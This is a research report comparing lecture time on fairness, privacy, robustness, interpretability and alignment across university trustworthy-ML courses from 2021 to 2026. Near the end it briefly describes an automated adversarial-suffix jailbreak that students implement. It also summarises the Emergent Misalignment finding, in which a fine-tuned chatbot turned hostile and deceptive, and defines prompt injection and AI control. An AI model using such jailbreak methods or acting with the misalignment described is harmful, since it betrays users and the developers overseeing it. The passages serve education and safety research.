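In autumn 2022 Wong taught an earlier course at Penn on finding and repairing faults in machine-learning models. Two of its 21 content lectures (10%) were on bias and another was on ethics. It had a different instructor and plan from the later Penn course, so it can't serve as the first year of the same series. Neither it nor British Columbia's 2022 course had a lecture on alignment. With those two included, 13 of 14 schedules from before 2023 have no alignment lecture.

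### A course that never taught fairness

Oh's course never had a lecture on fairness. The first offering, in winter 2022–23, had three blocks: generalization to new conditions, explainability and uncertainty. The second had the same three, as did the KAIST course in 2026, which added a final class on "advanced topics". Despite its title, "Trustworthy Machine Learning", the course covers only two of the five subjects, robustness and interpretability, so it isn't a combined course under the definition used here.

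The course left fairness out deliberately. Oh and four colleagues turned the first year's lectures into a textbook, also called *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). It covers the three blocks of the course in roughly 100 pages each and evaluation in about 20. It lists fairness, privacy and security, abuse of AI tools, environmental concern, and governance as core parts of the field that it does not cover. It does not list alignment among the topics it covers or the ones it omits.

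The book's focus on how a model arrives at a prediction, rather than on what it predicts, partly explains its choice of topics. If most photographs of cars in a training set also show a highway, a model can score well by recognizing highways. Ordinary training does not discourage this, and the model then fails on a car parked in a field. The three main topics all address this problem. Better generalization means getting the model to use the car and not the highway, explanations can reveal which of the two it used, and uncertainty estimates should indicate when a picture is unlike anything in the training set.

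Fairness could have fitted into this scheme, because a hiring model that relies on an applicant's gender uses the wrong cue, much as the car model does. The preface does mention models that use sensitive features and may treat demographic groups unfairly. The course description included the same remark for the first two years. By 2026 the remark was gone, and the description had a new sentence about the trouble foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) have with new combinations of familiar concepts.

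Oh's course had no lecture on fairness for language models to push out, although the course descriptions alone would suggest that this had happened. Language models don't appear in any of the listed lecture titles either, but the content may have changed more than the titles. In 2024 Oh's group, Scalable Trustworthy AI, told students that the textbook would not cover topics newly added to the course, and the 2026 page has the same warning.

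### The tally

| Course | Years compared | Fairness lectures | Change in fairness | Language-model lectures | What lost time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2021 to 2024 | 4 to 0 | Fell | 0 to 10 | All four original subjects |
| ETH Zurich | 2021 to 2025 | 1 to 0, after two years with 2 | Fell | 0 to 4 | Robustness first, then fairness, regulation and logic |
| Penn | 2024 to 2026 | About 4 (estimate) to 0 | Fell | Unknown to 4 | Fairness |
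| POSTECH | 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 1 | Fell | No clear gain | Fairness, code generation, copyright |
| British Columbia | 2022 to 2025 | 0.5 to 0.5 | Held | 0 to 2 | Adversarial robustness, industry |
| Cheng | 2023 to 2026 | 1 to 1 | Held | 0 to 1 | Physical adversarial examples, one class on privacy attacks |
| Virginia | 2024 to 2025 | 7 to 8 | Rose | 7 to 6 | Unlearning |
| Oh | 2022 to 2026 | 0 to 0 | Never taught | None named | No subject clearly |

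Lecture time on fairness fell in four of the eight courses, held steady in two and rose in one, while one course never covered it. Measuring British Columbia from 2021 instead of 2022 would make it a fifth course where that time fell, though for a reason that predates ChatGPT. Leaving out Stanford and ETH reduces the number of falls from four to two and doesn't change the other counts.

The two courses that held fairness steady started with at most one lecture on it. An instructor with a single fairness lecture can cut it only by dropping the subject, and may be reluctant to do that in a course on trustworthy machine learning. Stanford, ETH, Penn and POSTECH all had at least two fairness lectures at some point, so they had more to cut. Virginia had the most and cut nothing, so this can be only part of the explanation.

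Five of the eight courses added lectures on language models, counting Penn, whose two lectures on training from human preferences appear from the reading list to be new. Fairness lost time in three of the five (Stanford, ETH and Penn) and kept its time in the other two. It lost the most time of any subject only at Penn, where the evidence is weakest. At Stanford and ETH, other subjects lost as much. British Columbia took time from adversarial robustness, industry and homework, while Cheng made most of the room by dropping an exam and combining classes on attacks.

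## Course schedules since autumn 2023

Because most combined courses have only one public schedule, this section compares recent courses as a group with those taught before 2023. Across 17 courses taught since autumn 2023, fairness averages 10% of the content lectures, down from 23% in the earlier group. Alignment averages 3%, up from about 1%, and only one of the 17 courses gives it more than one lecture.

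### The sample

The sample uses each course's latest schedule that is complete enough to count, so no course gets double weight, as Wisconsin did in the earlier table. Seven of the 17 courses appeared earlier in this report: Stanford, ETH Zurich, British Columbia, Penn, Virginia, POSTECH and Cheng's course, which is now at Penn State. Stanford and ETH no longer have lectures on three of the five subjects, but leaving them out would hide the fact that both dropped fairness.

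The other ten courses are new. In autumn 2023, Shokri (2023) scheduled three weeks on robustness, four on privacy and two on fairness for *CS5562* at the National University of Singapore (NUS), followed by two on federated learning. Phan (2023) gave fairness and interpretability a week each in *DS 789 Trustworthy AI* at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) that term. Neither course had a lecture on language models, although ChatGPT had been released nine months earlier. A University of Illinois course followed in spring 2024.

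Three of the new schedules are from autumn 2025. At the University of Southern California, Razaviyayn and Sharan taught the subject through optimization, the mathematics behind training a model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Bindschaedler, 2025), a University of Florida course, combined lectures with weekly discussions of papers. In *CS 690* at UMass Amherst, Bagdasarian asked students to invent an AI startup and spend the term attacking and defending it.

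The last four schedules are from 2026. Yao Li (not the Li who taught at Illinois in 2021) ran a course on AI security and trustworthiness at the University of North Carolina (UNC). Dziedzic and Boenisch (2026) taught at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz), experts gave the opening lectures and students presented the later topics. Dutta (2026) drafted the only autumn 2026 schedule in the sample, for *Responsible, Trustworthy, and Sustainable Engineering AI* at the University of Maryland.

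| Course | Content lectures | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Alignment | Uncertainty and other | Language-model lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri, NUS, autumn 2023 | 11 | 3.5 (32%) | 5 (45%) | 2.5 (23%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phan, NJIT, autumn 2023 | 9 | 2.5 (28%) | 1.5 (17%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (11%) | 0 | 3 (33%) | 0 |
| Illinois, spring 2024 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) | 1 (8%) | 0 | 3 (25%) | 0 |
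| Stanford, autumn 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) | 9 (90%) | 10 (100%) |
| Fioretto, Virginia, spring 2025 | 25 | 6.5 (26%) | 8 (32%) | 8 (32%) | 0 | 0.5 (2%) | 2 (8%) | 6 (24%) |
| University of British Columbia, spring 2025 | 7 | 1.5 (21%) | 1.5 (21%) | 0.5 (7%) | 1 (14%) | 0.5 (7%) | 2 (29%) | 2 (29%) |
| Park, POSTECH, spring 2025 | 23 | 3 (13%) | 6 (26%) | 1 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 13 (57%) | 0 |
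| Razaviyayn and Sharan, USC, autumn 2025 | 12 | 3.5 (29%) | 5 (42%) | 2.5 (21%) | 0 | 1 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Bindschaedler, Florida, autumn 2025 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 5 (42%) | 0 | 2 (17%) | 1 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Bagdasarian, UMass, autumn 2025 | 18 | 5.5 (31%) | 7 (39%) | 1 (6%) | 0 | 0.5 (3%) | 4 (22%) | 11 (61%) |
| ETH Zurich, autumn 2025 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
| University of Pennsylvania, spring 2026 | 18 | 6 (33%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (22%) | 2 (11%) | 6 (33%) | 4 (22%) |
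| *IST 597*, Penn State, spring 2026 | 24 | 8 (33%) | 6 (25%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 0 | 7 (29%) | 1 (4%) |
| Yao Li, UNC, spring 2026 | 19 | 8 (42%) | 2 (11%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 0 | 7 (37%) | 7 (37%) |
| TU Graz, summer 2026 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 0 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Dziedzic and Boenisch, CISPA, summer 2026 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) | 0 | 1 (10%) | 0 |
| Dutta, Maryland, autumn 2026 | 11 | 1.5 (14%) | 1 (9%) | 1 (9%) | 3 (27%) | 0 | 4.5 (41%) | 3 (27%) |
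| All 17 | 239 | 67.5 (28%) | 58 (24%) | 24 (10%) | 17 (7%) | 6 (3%) | 66.5 (28%) | 48 (20%) |
| Average share, these 17 | | 28% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 3% | 28% | 20% |
| Average share, ten schedules before 2023 | | 21% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 1% | 22% | 0% |

Model stealing counts as privacy here, as it did for Cheng's course. Federated learning also counts as privacy unless the instructor names another subject, as Shokri did for a week on its robustness and fairness. The classes called "Safety and Alignment" at USC and Florida count entirely as alignment. The one at Virginia counts half as alignment and half as robustness, because Fioretto's later classes under "Safety" are about attacks and distribution shift.

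The CISPA row is the least exact. Students there watched recorded lectures at home and came to class with questions, so the row counts question sessions. The TU Graz row covers only the experts' lectures. Few titles at UMass mention language models, so that count relies on the assigned papers.

### Less fairness, and not only because of language models

The average share of lectures on fairness fell by more than half, and the share on interpretability fell by half. The shares for robustness, privacy and the mixed category each rose by about six percentage points. Four of the 17 courses (Stanford, Florida, ETH and Penn) have no fairness lecture, compared with one of the ten earlier schedules. Another four spend at least 20% of their lectures on fairness, compared with six of the earlier ten.

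Lectures on language models grew from none to an average of 20%, or 15% without Stanford, but they do not seem to explain all of the fall in fairness teaching. If they did, courses with no language-model lectures should still give fairness about 23%, but the eight such courses average 13%. The nine courses with language-model lectures average 7%. Language models may have displaced some fairness teaching, but the same difference would appear if security researchers liked teaching language models and had never taught much fairness.

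Fairness's share of lecture time more likely fell gradually than suddenly. It averaged 16% in the seven combined courses with countable schedules from the 2023–24 academic year (NUS, NJIT, ETH, POSTECH, Stanford, Virginia and Illinois), and it averages 8% in the 14 schedules in the table from autumn 2024 onwards.

The 17 schedules show a fall of 13 percentage points, a little over twice the standard error of about six points. A gap that large would be unlikely to come from chance if both groups were random samples. However, the groups include only courses with public schedules, and most of the recent courses are not in the earlier group. The earlier average also depends heavily on two courses, Stanford's CS 335 and the one at Mainz, that spent about half their lectures on fairness. Without them it would be 17%. Adding the four other early schedules described in previous sections brings it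 to 20%.

The change has the same direction after each of these adjustments, but its size varies. The comparison is decent evidence that the combined courses visible today spend less time on fairness than those visible before 2023, but it cannot show what caused the fall.

### Where fairness still has several lectures

The University of Illinois course spent three weeks on fairness, which shows that it has not become a token subject everywhere. One week covered outcome discrimination, in which a model's decisions favour one group. Another covered quality disparity, in which a model is less accurate for one group, and the third covered applications in health care. Only robustness got more time. The course had no lecture on language models, however, so it doesn't show that an instructor can fit in both language models and this much material on fairness.

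Virginia's course does fit both in, partly because two of its fairness lectures are about language models.

At USC, Razaviyayn and Sharan gave fairness two full sessions of three hours and twenty minutes, and part of a third. The sessions covered individual and group fairness, the conflicts between definitions, and multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups as well as overall. For example, among borrowers given a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% of the women should repay, as should about 70% of the people over 60 and about 70% of the women over 60.

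Some of the papers that students presented in these sessions were about language models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* is about whether a chatbot treats its users differently according to who they are. Another paper was about why language models hallucinate, which fits a class on calibration. Fairness kept the same number of sessions. In spring 2025, USC also offered a separate course on the social biases of large pretrained models, so a student there could have studied language models mainly as a fairness problem.

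### Where fairness has one lecture or less

Bindschaedler introduces the Florida course with three faults of machine-learning models. Tiny changes to an input can fool them, they can memorize their training data, and people often cannot explain their decisions. These faults correspond to robustness, privacy and interpretability, which take up 11 of the 12 content weeks. The remaining week covers safety and alignment. Fairness appears in neither the course description nor the schedule.

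Bagdasarian's course at UMass had one class on fairness and bias, with one assigned paper, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. The noise and clipping that protect individual records during training tend to reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples, so a privacy measure can make a model less fair. A student who read only this paper would not learn the definitions of fairness that other courses spend a week or more on.

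The UMass course used to share the number 690F with an earlier course by a different teacher. Przemyslaw Grabowicz taught the earlier course in 2022, and Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690F* (2022) lists its topics as explainability, fairness, causal validity and transparency. UMass Amherst's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the same description. By 2025, when Bagdasarian taught 690F, it was mostly about privacy and security. The teacher and probably the whole plan had changed, so this is not an example of displacement.

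The CISPA course is a better test because the same two people taught it in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 plan lists separate sessions on fairness and explainability (Boenisch, 2025). In 2026 the two subjects shared one session and one tutorial. That year, model stealing had two sessions, and data provenance, which was new to the course, had a lecture, a tutorial and an assignment. Under the counting rule, fairness fell from one session out of nine to half a session out of ten.

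The homework changed too. In both years the instructors planned a fairness assignment in which students would train a classifier to do as well as possible on demographic parity. In June 2026 the teaching team instead released an assignment on forging watermarks, worth 10% of the grade. ETH had made a similar exchange in 2025. Including CISPA, five of the nine courses with schedules for more than one year have reduced their lecture time on fairness. CISPA's new material, though, covered generative AI in general rather than language models specifically.

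Cornell Tech's autumn 2025 course also spends little time on fairness. Its public schedule, which stops at October 27 and so is not in the table, lists one guest lecture on the topic. The course description includes safety, security, privacy, alignment and adversarial robustness, but not fairness.

### Courses without a countable schedule

Some instructors let students' choice of papers determine how much time each area gets. RPI's *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gittens, 2025) has one introductory lecture on each of the five areas. Students then teach most of the classes, choosing from about 40 papers, with 45 minutes for each presentation and 20 for discussion.

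Gittens's definition of alignment also overlaps with fairness, because it includes the question of how to measure whether language models avoid biased, toxic, illegal or privacy-sensitive content. A student could reasonably present a paper on racial bias in a chatbot under either heading. If other instructors adopt this definition, some fairness teaching will move into lectures called "alignment", and counting lectures by title will overstate how much fairness teaching students have lost.

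Ullman (2025) likewise let students' interests shape *CS 7880* at Northeastern University. Ullman proposed six themes, including one on fairness with five topics and one on privacy with five. The course overview mentions safety, but none of the themes is about it.

The two course descriptions and one draft available for autumn 2026 point in both directions and are too little evidence to show whether the decline has continued. KTH (2026), the technical university in Stockholm, lists "fairness and diversity" first among its course's main subjects. UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), the new name for Bagdasarian's course, will cover "privacy, security, societal, and environmental risks", according to its description, but how much of this will be fairness is unclear. Dutta's draft for Maryland includes one week on fairness.

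### What the alignment lectures assign

Seven of the 17 recent courses have at least half a lecture on alignment, compared with one of the ten earlier schedules. No earlier schedule had more than one lecture on the topic, and among the recent courses only Penn's has more than one.

| Course | Class | Listed material | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | Two classes | RLHF, direct preference optimization | Training methods |
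| Stanford | Half a class | Data for fine-tuning and for learning from human or AI feedback | Training methods |
| University of British Columbia | "LLMs: Alignment and Jailbreaking Attacks" | The title only | Jailbreaks, and alignment of an unstated kind |
| Bagdasarian, UMass | "Security. Alignment Attacks" | One paper on emergent misalignment; an assignment on attacks and RLHF | Attacks and unintended behaviour |
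| Fioretto, Virginia | "Safety and Alignment" | The instructor's slides, no papers | Unstated |
| Razaviyayn and Sharan, USC | "AI Safety, Alignment" | None | Unstated |
| Bindschaedler, Florida | "Safety & Alignment" | A class discussion, no named papers | Unstated |

Training methods are the most common topic in alignment classes whose content is known. Courses outside the table follow the same pattern. At Wayne State University, *CSC 5991* (2026) covers RLHF, Constitutional AI and red-teaming as approaches to alignment and safety. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Columbia's *B9145*, a course mostly about distribution shift and uncertainty, covers RLHF in a class that also explains how developers train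 language models.

Most instructors cover jailbreaks under security, so the topic takes up more time than these alignment lectures suggest. Bagdasarian's class on the subject assigned *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which "aligned" means little more than trained to refuse harmful requests. The attack automatically searches for a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. Students had to implement the search, add a defence to their own product, and report how often the attack worked before and after. One discussion question was whether the guardrails from alignment are "fundamentally brittle".

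At UNC, Yao Li had one class on jailbreak attacks, one on defences and none called alignment. At Virginia, Fioretto assigned no papers for the introductory class on safety and alignment, and 11 for the classes on jailbreaking and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In September, Razaviyayn and Sharan had students present a paper on jailbreaking and one on deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Those presentations were in a session on backdoors and adversarial robustness, well before the class on alignment.

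Someone who sees refusal as the core of alignment could count all the jailbreaking classes toward it. That would raise alignment from six lectures to about 13 of 239, or 5%. Four of the 17 courses would then spend more than one lecture on alignment, up from one course. Penn would have three lectures, UNC two, and Virginia and UMass one and a half each. But most of the added time would cover people attacking models rather than a model pursuing something its developers did not intend.

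At Florida, alignment is the last subject before the final review. At USC it came on December 3, two weeks after students had presented their projects, and Penn put its two alignment lectures last. Late topics are the easiest to lose, as happened with Liu's safety classes at Johns Hopkins in 2022. Similarly, CISPA's instructors took memorization and governance off the final exam in 2026 because students had too little time to learn them, and turned the last class into a general question session.

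### Deception, loss of control and catastrophic risk

None of the 17 courses has a lecture title about loss of control, catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developers. Bagdasarian's course included a class titled "Propaganda, Misinformation, and Deception", but it was about people using models to mislead others.

The nearest thing to a class on alignment is Bagdasarian's class on alignment attacks. Its one paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a chatbot to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, including ones about how AI should treat people. The result matters to safety researchers because nobody had trained the model to behave that way outside programming. The course presents it as a security problem, between watermarks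 and defences against prompt injection. That placement makes sense because an attacker who can supply training data could cause the effect deliberately, but students might not learn why the same result worries people when there is no attacker.

Four other courses, at British Columbia, Virginia, USC and Florida, have classes that could have covered these risks. The total ranges from zero, counting only courses that name the subject in a title, to five of 17 (29%), if all four covered it and the UMass class counts. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because a single class called "Safety and Alignment" has to introduce the whole field, and such an introduction usually starts with RLHF.

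TU Graz had two lectures on safe reinforcement learning, one on testing and one on shields. A shield is a second program that checks each action a system is about to take and blocks those that could break a safety rule. Shields are relevant to control because they limit what a system can do, but someone has to write the rule and model the system's surroundings in advance, which is feasible for a warehouse robot but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. Both lectures count as "other". Counting them as alignment, as the earlier table generously did for a similar class at Johns Hopkins, would give Graz two alignment lectures and make it a second exception to the limit.

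Some courses that don't meet the definition of a combined course still assign readings on the wider problem. At Simon Fraser University, SFU (2026) assigned *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's list of open problems in keeping advanced AI safe, for a two-hour overview of trustworthiness in language models and agents. The overview had three other readings, so the subject got only part of one class. Some of the course material comes from Hendrycks's "Introduction to ML Safety", but the two courses overlap most in the lectures on robustness, of which there were five. At Cornell Tech, a class on definitions included *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes proving mathematically that an AI system will stay within safety limits.

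The only full lecture with a title about human control was Shi Feng's "Mechanisms of Human Oversight in Training AI Systems", given on February 23 in *Trustworthy AI* at George Washington University (Pless, 2026). Oversight is a central part of the alignment problem because people have to judge a system's work to correct it, and that work can become harder to check. The course also had invited speakers on subjects including product liability, publishing, food assistance and art. It had no separate lecture on fairness, privacy, robustness or interpretability, so it is not in the table either.

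A university that gives alignment little time in a combined course may still teach it separately. At UMass, Bagdasarian's autumn course spent half a lecture on alignment, and the following spring Niekum (2026) taught a whole course on it, *CS 690S*, which covered methods for fitting the objectives and behaviour of AI systems to human values.

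## Why the time is divided this way

The 27 schedules in the two main tables average about 14 content lectures, so every instructor has to leave something out, but the lack of time doesn't explain which subjects they drop. Dougherty (2026) makes a similar point in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* about instructors who consider a theory course too full for ethics, noting that instructors of equally full courses on machine learning and software engineering have found time for it.

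Stanford's instructors explained their choice of subjects by citing the attention language models had received since ChatGPT, but hardly any other instructors have publicly explained theirs. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from catalogue entries, instructors' profiles and the other courses a university offers.

### Definitions of trust

The University of Toronto defines trust in terms of security and privacy for both CSC2559H and ECE1784H, an engineering version of the course. The three subjects of Virginia Tech's ECE 6514 are security, privacy and data quality. Data quality includes data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. The catalogue description of the University of Illinois' CS 442 (2022) also includes data valuation, along with attacks, defences and differential privacy. None of the four entries lists fairness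 as a topic.

These definitions are older than the boom in language models. The University of Illinois' *CS 442* (2026) has the same course description as in autumn 2022. Virginia Tech's Ruoxi Jia was already teaching a trustworthy machine learning course when the Sanghani Center (2021), a research centre there, introduced her as a new member that April. Where a university defines trust as security and privacy, an instructor can leave out fairness and still follow the description.

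In 2021, Bo Li's course at Illinois had one class on fairness. The 2023 version, *CS 442* (Li, 2023), had a different course number but nearly the same overview, and none of its 19 content lectures had fairness in the title. About 12 were on attacks and defences, and two were on privacy. The course ended with a class on diffusion models, which generate images, and a class on foundation models that may have touched on fairness. The definition hardly changed between the two versions, so it can't have caused the cut, but it may have made fairness the easiest class to drop. Including Illinois, six of the ten courses with schedules for more than one year have cut their lecture time on fairness.

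A broader definition was available at the time. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, independently published the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* in 2022. In a summary of the book, he puts fairness first among the things a model needs besides accuracy, ahead of resistance to tampering, reliability in new conditions and being understandable to people.

In *Trust in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2021) used four qualities that make people trustworthy: accuracy, reliability, openness and selflessness. Manning released this earlier draft but did not publish the book. In slides for IBM Research (2022), Varshney sorted technical subjects under similar headings, placing fairness under reliability with distribution shift and adversarial attacks, and value alignment with explainability and transparency.

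The draft also covered privacy, so one general textbook covered all five subjects more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Of the ten schedules from before 2023, only Liu's at Johns Hopkins also covered all five. Liu's definition was similarly broad, and the course description included fair learning, safe learning, privacy and AI safety.

But a definition does not determine how an instructor divides the lectures. In *COMP 6211I Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cheng (2023) described the course in almost the same words as Toronto but gave fairness a class. The University of British Columbia named fairness in its 2022 description and gave it half a class. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues call fairness and privacy core parts of the field but cover neither. Catalogue entries also go out of date. Tübingen's lists winter 2022 as the last time Oh's course ran, although Oh taught it again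 a year later.

Whether a course is called "trustworthy" or "responsible" may matter as much as its description. In *Responsible Machine Learning*, a master's course in Paris, Bellet and Vayatis (2025) name privacy, fairness and explainability as the three main issues. The responsible data science course at the University of Illinois Chicago spent two classes on definitions of fairness alone. If instructors who care most about fairness now prefer "responsible", a count made up mostly of courses called "trustworthy" will understate how much universities teach about fairness.

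### The instructor's own research

Instructors often write the course description themselves, so the definition may simply reflect what they study. Five instructors have public accounts of their research to compare with their courses. Four of these accounts come from Farnadi, who taught the HEC Montréal course, from Shokri's profile page, from Penn State's *Jinyuan Jia* and from the Sanghani Center's *News featuring Ruoxi Jia*. For Michael Kearns, who teaches Ethical Algorithm Design at the University of Pennsylvania, the reading list is a better guide. He had co-written three of the seven papers on fair machine learning that he assigned in 2026.

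| Instructor | Research | What the course teaches most |
|---|---|---|
| Farnadi, HEC Montréal, 2022 | Algorithmic fairness, responsible AI | Fairness (36%) |
| Shokri, NUS, 2023 | Data privacy, trustworthy machine learning | Privacy (45%) |
| Kearns, Penn, 2026 | Machine learning theory, including fairness and privacy | Fairness (45%) |
| Ruoxi Jia, Virginia Tech | Data valuation, privacy, adversarial and explainable machine learning | Security, privacy and data quality, from the description |
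| Jinyuan Jia, Penn State, 2023 | Security and privacy, trustworthy machine learning | Attacks and defences, from the description |

All five match, though some of the matches are loose. Jinyuan Jia's course was almost certain to match because "security and privacy" fits so many courses. Virginia Tech's entry is stronger evidence because data valuation is an unusual topic and one of Ruoxi Jia's specialities. Farnadi and Shokri are the clearest cases, since each covered several subjects and gave the most time to their own. If research interests made no difference, both would do this by chance about one time in 12 (one in four for Farnadi's four subjects multiplied by one in three for Shokri's three).

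Courses do not always cover the subjects their instructors have published on. Bastani had published on fairness and Steinhardt on AI accidents, but the courses they helped teach at Penn and Berkeley had no lectures on those subjects.

Research interests also explain the differences between courses better than they explain changes within a single course. Datta and Mitchell taught Stanford's course when it had four fairness lectures and again when it had none. Their interests may have changed in between, as other people's did. Varshney's summary of the 2022 book began with fairness, but Varshney's CV (2026) lists AI governance, alignment and safety first among machine-learning interests, and fairness and privacy near the end. The order of a list is weak evidence, but the change fits the rapid growth in conference papers on language models.

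A change of teacher can change the subjects outright, as it did at UMass.

### Fairness and safety in separate courses

An instructor may also leave a subject out because a colleague teaches it, and Penn is the best example. Kearns ran pilot versions of Ethical Algorithm Design in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Penn has offered it formally every spring since 2022. The 2026 schedule has 21 content lectures, if a date listed under two topics counts as half a lecture for each.

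| Subject | Penn's combined course, 2026 | Ethical Algorithm Design, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 7.5 |
| Fairness | 0 | 9.5 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 0 |
| Alignment | 2 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 4 | 0 |
| Generative AI in general | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 3 |

The two courses barely overlap, and together they cover all five subjects. The fairness lectures are thorough. They begin with two and a half classes on COMPAS, in which students read the accusation of bias, the company's reply and the data. Seven more classes cover definitions, methods and "bias bounties", which reward people for finding groups on which a model performs poorly. Neither course has a lecture on catastrophic risk.

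This counts as relocation because fairness apparently left the combined course while another course taught it. But both courses ran in 2024, and both apparently covered fairness then. Kearns's course may have made fairness easier to cut in 2026, but something else must have created the need to cut it, probably the new lectures on training from human preferences.

The move also changes who learns about fairness. If 100 students took the combined course in 2024, all of them probably heard roughly four lectures on it. If 30 of the next 100 also take Kearns's course, those 30 will hear nine or ten, and the other 70 will hear none. Penn reduces the gap somewhat by counting Kearns's course toward the engineering ethics requirement in six degree programs, including computer science, but students in other programs don't have that incentive to take it.

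Many universities have no ethics requirement. Dougherty cites a study by Barkhuff and Zegura in which 55% of 100 American bachelor's programs required some ethics instruction, either in a separate course or within a technical one. Dougherty also cites a study by Weichert and colleagues in which 33% of 250 programs required a separate computing ethics course. Neither study measured fairness instruction, and most students in combined courses probably already have a bachelor's degree, so the figures are only a rough guide to what those students have already learned.

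The course on trustworthy machine learning left the University of Tübingen when its teacher, Oh, moved to KAIST. A later Tübingen course list omits it but includes a new master's course, *AI Safety*, which Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping taught in summer 2026 with a focus on language models and agents.

The module description for the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* lists robustness, jailbreaking, interpretability and watermarking. The course also covers more alignment than most combined courses, including emergent misalignment, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work is hard to check) and AI control (limiting the harm a system could do even if it worked against its developers). It counts as a combined course because it covers three of the five subjects, but it has no public schedule from which to count lectures.

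A Tübingen student can therefore still study robustness and interpretability, and can now also study alignment. Fairness, which Oh never lectured on, may come up in a seminar on the ethics and philosophy of machine learning. Uncertainty, one of the three blocks of Oh's course, no longer has a course named for it, although Tübingen's course on probabilistic machine learning probably covers some of it. Oh's lectures did not cover privacy, and the safety module's description does not mention it.

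The University of California San Diego has a similar course with a full schedule, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI*, for which Wang (2025) planned 15 content lectures. Four (27%) were on watermarking and the detection of AI-generated content, about three and a half (23%) were on attacks and defences, and privacy and alignment had one each. None of the lectures or listed student presentations was about fairness.

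Wang also gave a lecture called "Existential Threats of AI", in which students discussed their opinions after learning how the technology works. San Diego's course is the only combined course discussed here with a lecture title about catastrophic risk. Alignment and catastrophic risk together still had two of its 15 lectures (13%), while watermarking and detection had four.

Most of the recent courses in the averages have "trustworthy" in the title, so the averages can miss alignment lectures in courses named for safety, as the two safety courses show. They can also miss fairness lectures in courses named for responsibility. Neither safety course shows that alignment had moved out of an older course.

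### Methods, exercises and software

Privacy has a method students can prove something about and software they can run, which makes it easier to teach. The standard private training method, DP-SGD, calculates how each example in a batch would change the model and shrinks any change above a set limit. It then sums the changes, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the model. Because no single example can change the total by more than the limit, students can calculate how much noise a given level of privacy needs.

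Razaviyayn and Sharan built their USC course around mathematical tools of this kind. They gave privacy five of the 12 sessions and covered alignment last, in one session. Their other tools suit robustness and fairness. An instructor can describe adversarial training as finding the model that does best against the worst allowed change to each input. Fair training can mean finding the most accurate model whose decisions differ between groups by no more than a set amount.

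RLHF is also an optimization problem. The developer usually trains the model to maximize its average score from a reward model, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This would have fitted the USC course's plan well, so a lack of mathematics doesn't explain why alignment got only one session.

The best evidence that settled methods affect how lecture time is divided comes from the University of Pennsylvania. In slides introducing the 2025 course, Kearns told students that explainability methods were very new and that work on robustness was in its early days. Kearns was firmer on privacy, rejecting anonymization and presenting randomization as the right approach. Kearns also warned that generative AI makes all of these problems harder to define and to defend against. A year later, 17 of the 21 content lectures were on fairness and privacy, one was on generative AI, and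 explainability and robustness had none of their own. Most other instructors don't seem to judge robustness the same way, since it has the largest average share of lecture time in the recent combined courses.

Fairness lost its place despite having settled methods, which suggests that settled methods don't decide how courses divide their time. Varshney's chapter *Fairness*, in the 2021 Manning draft, uses a fictional health insurer that has to choose which patients get extra care. It covers several measures that students can calculate from a table of results. Statistical parity difference shows how far a model is from demographic parity, and average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps that equalized odds requires to be zero.

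The risk score in the opening example flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other, a statistical parity difference of 30 percentage points. Its detection rates are equal across the two groups and its false-alarm rates differ by 15 points, so its average odds difference is 7.5 points. Students can calculate both measures by hand and then argue about which one matters.

Fairness also has methods for correcting a model and software to run them. An instructor can teach students to adjust the training data, add a constraint during training or change the model's decisions afterwards, and Kearns assigned a paper on each of the last two. According to the podcast ACM ByteCast, Varshney helped develop AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit, and a similar one for explainability. Interpretability also has tools such as LIME and SHAP. Both subjects have lost lecture share despite the available software,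 and interpretability's average share is half what it was before 2023.

The same explanation fits new subjects better, which reach courses late. According to Virginia Tech's course description, recent work on trustworthy machine learning was scattered across research papers and missing from textbooks. A 2020 course on dependable AI at the University of Illinois had no textbook because the area was changing too fast, though it referred students to IBM's toolbox for adversarial robustness. In 2025, Park still put generative AI under "miscellaneous topics", while the course description named conformal prediction, unlearning and differential privacy.

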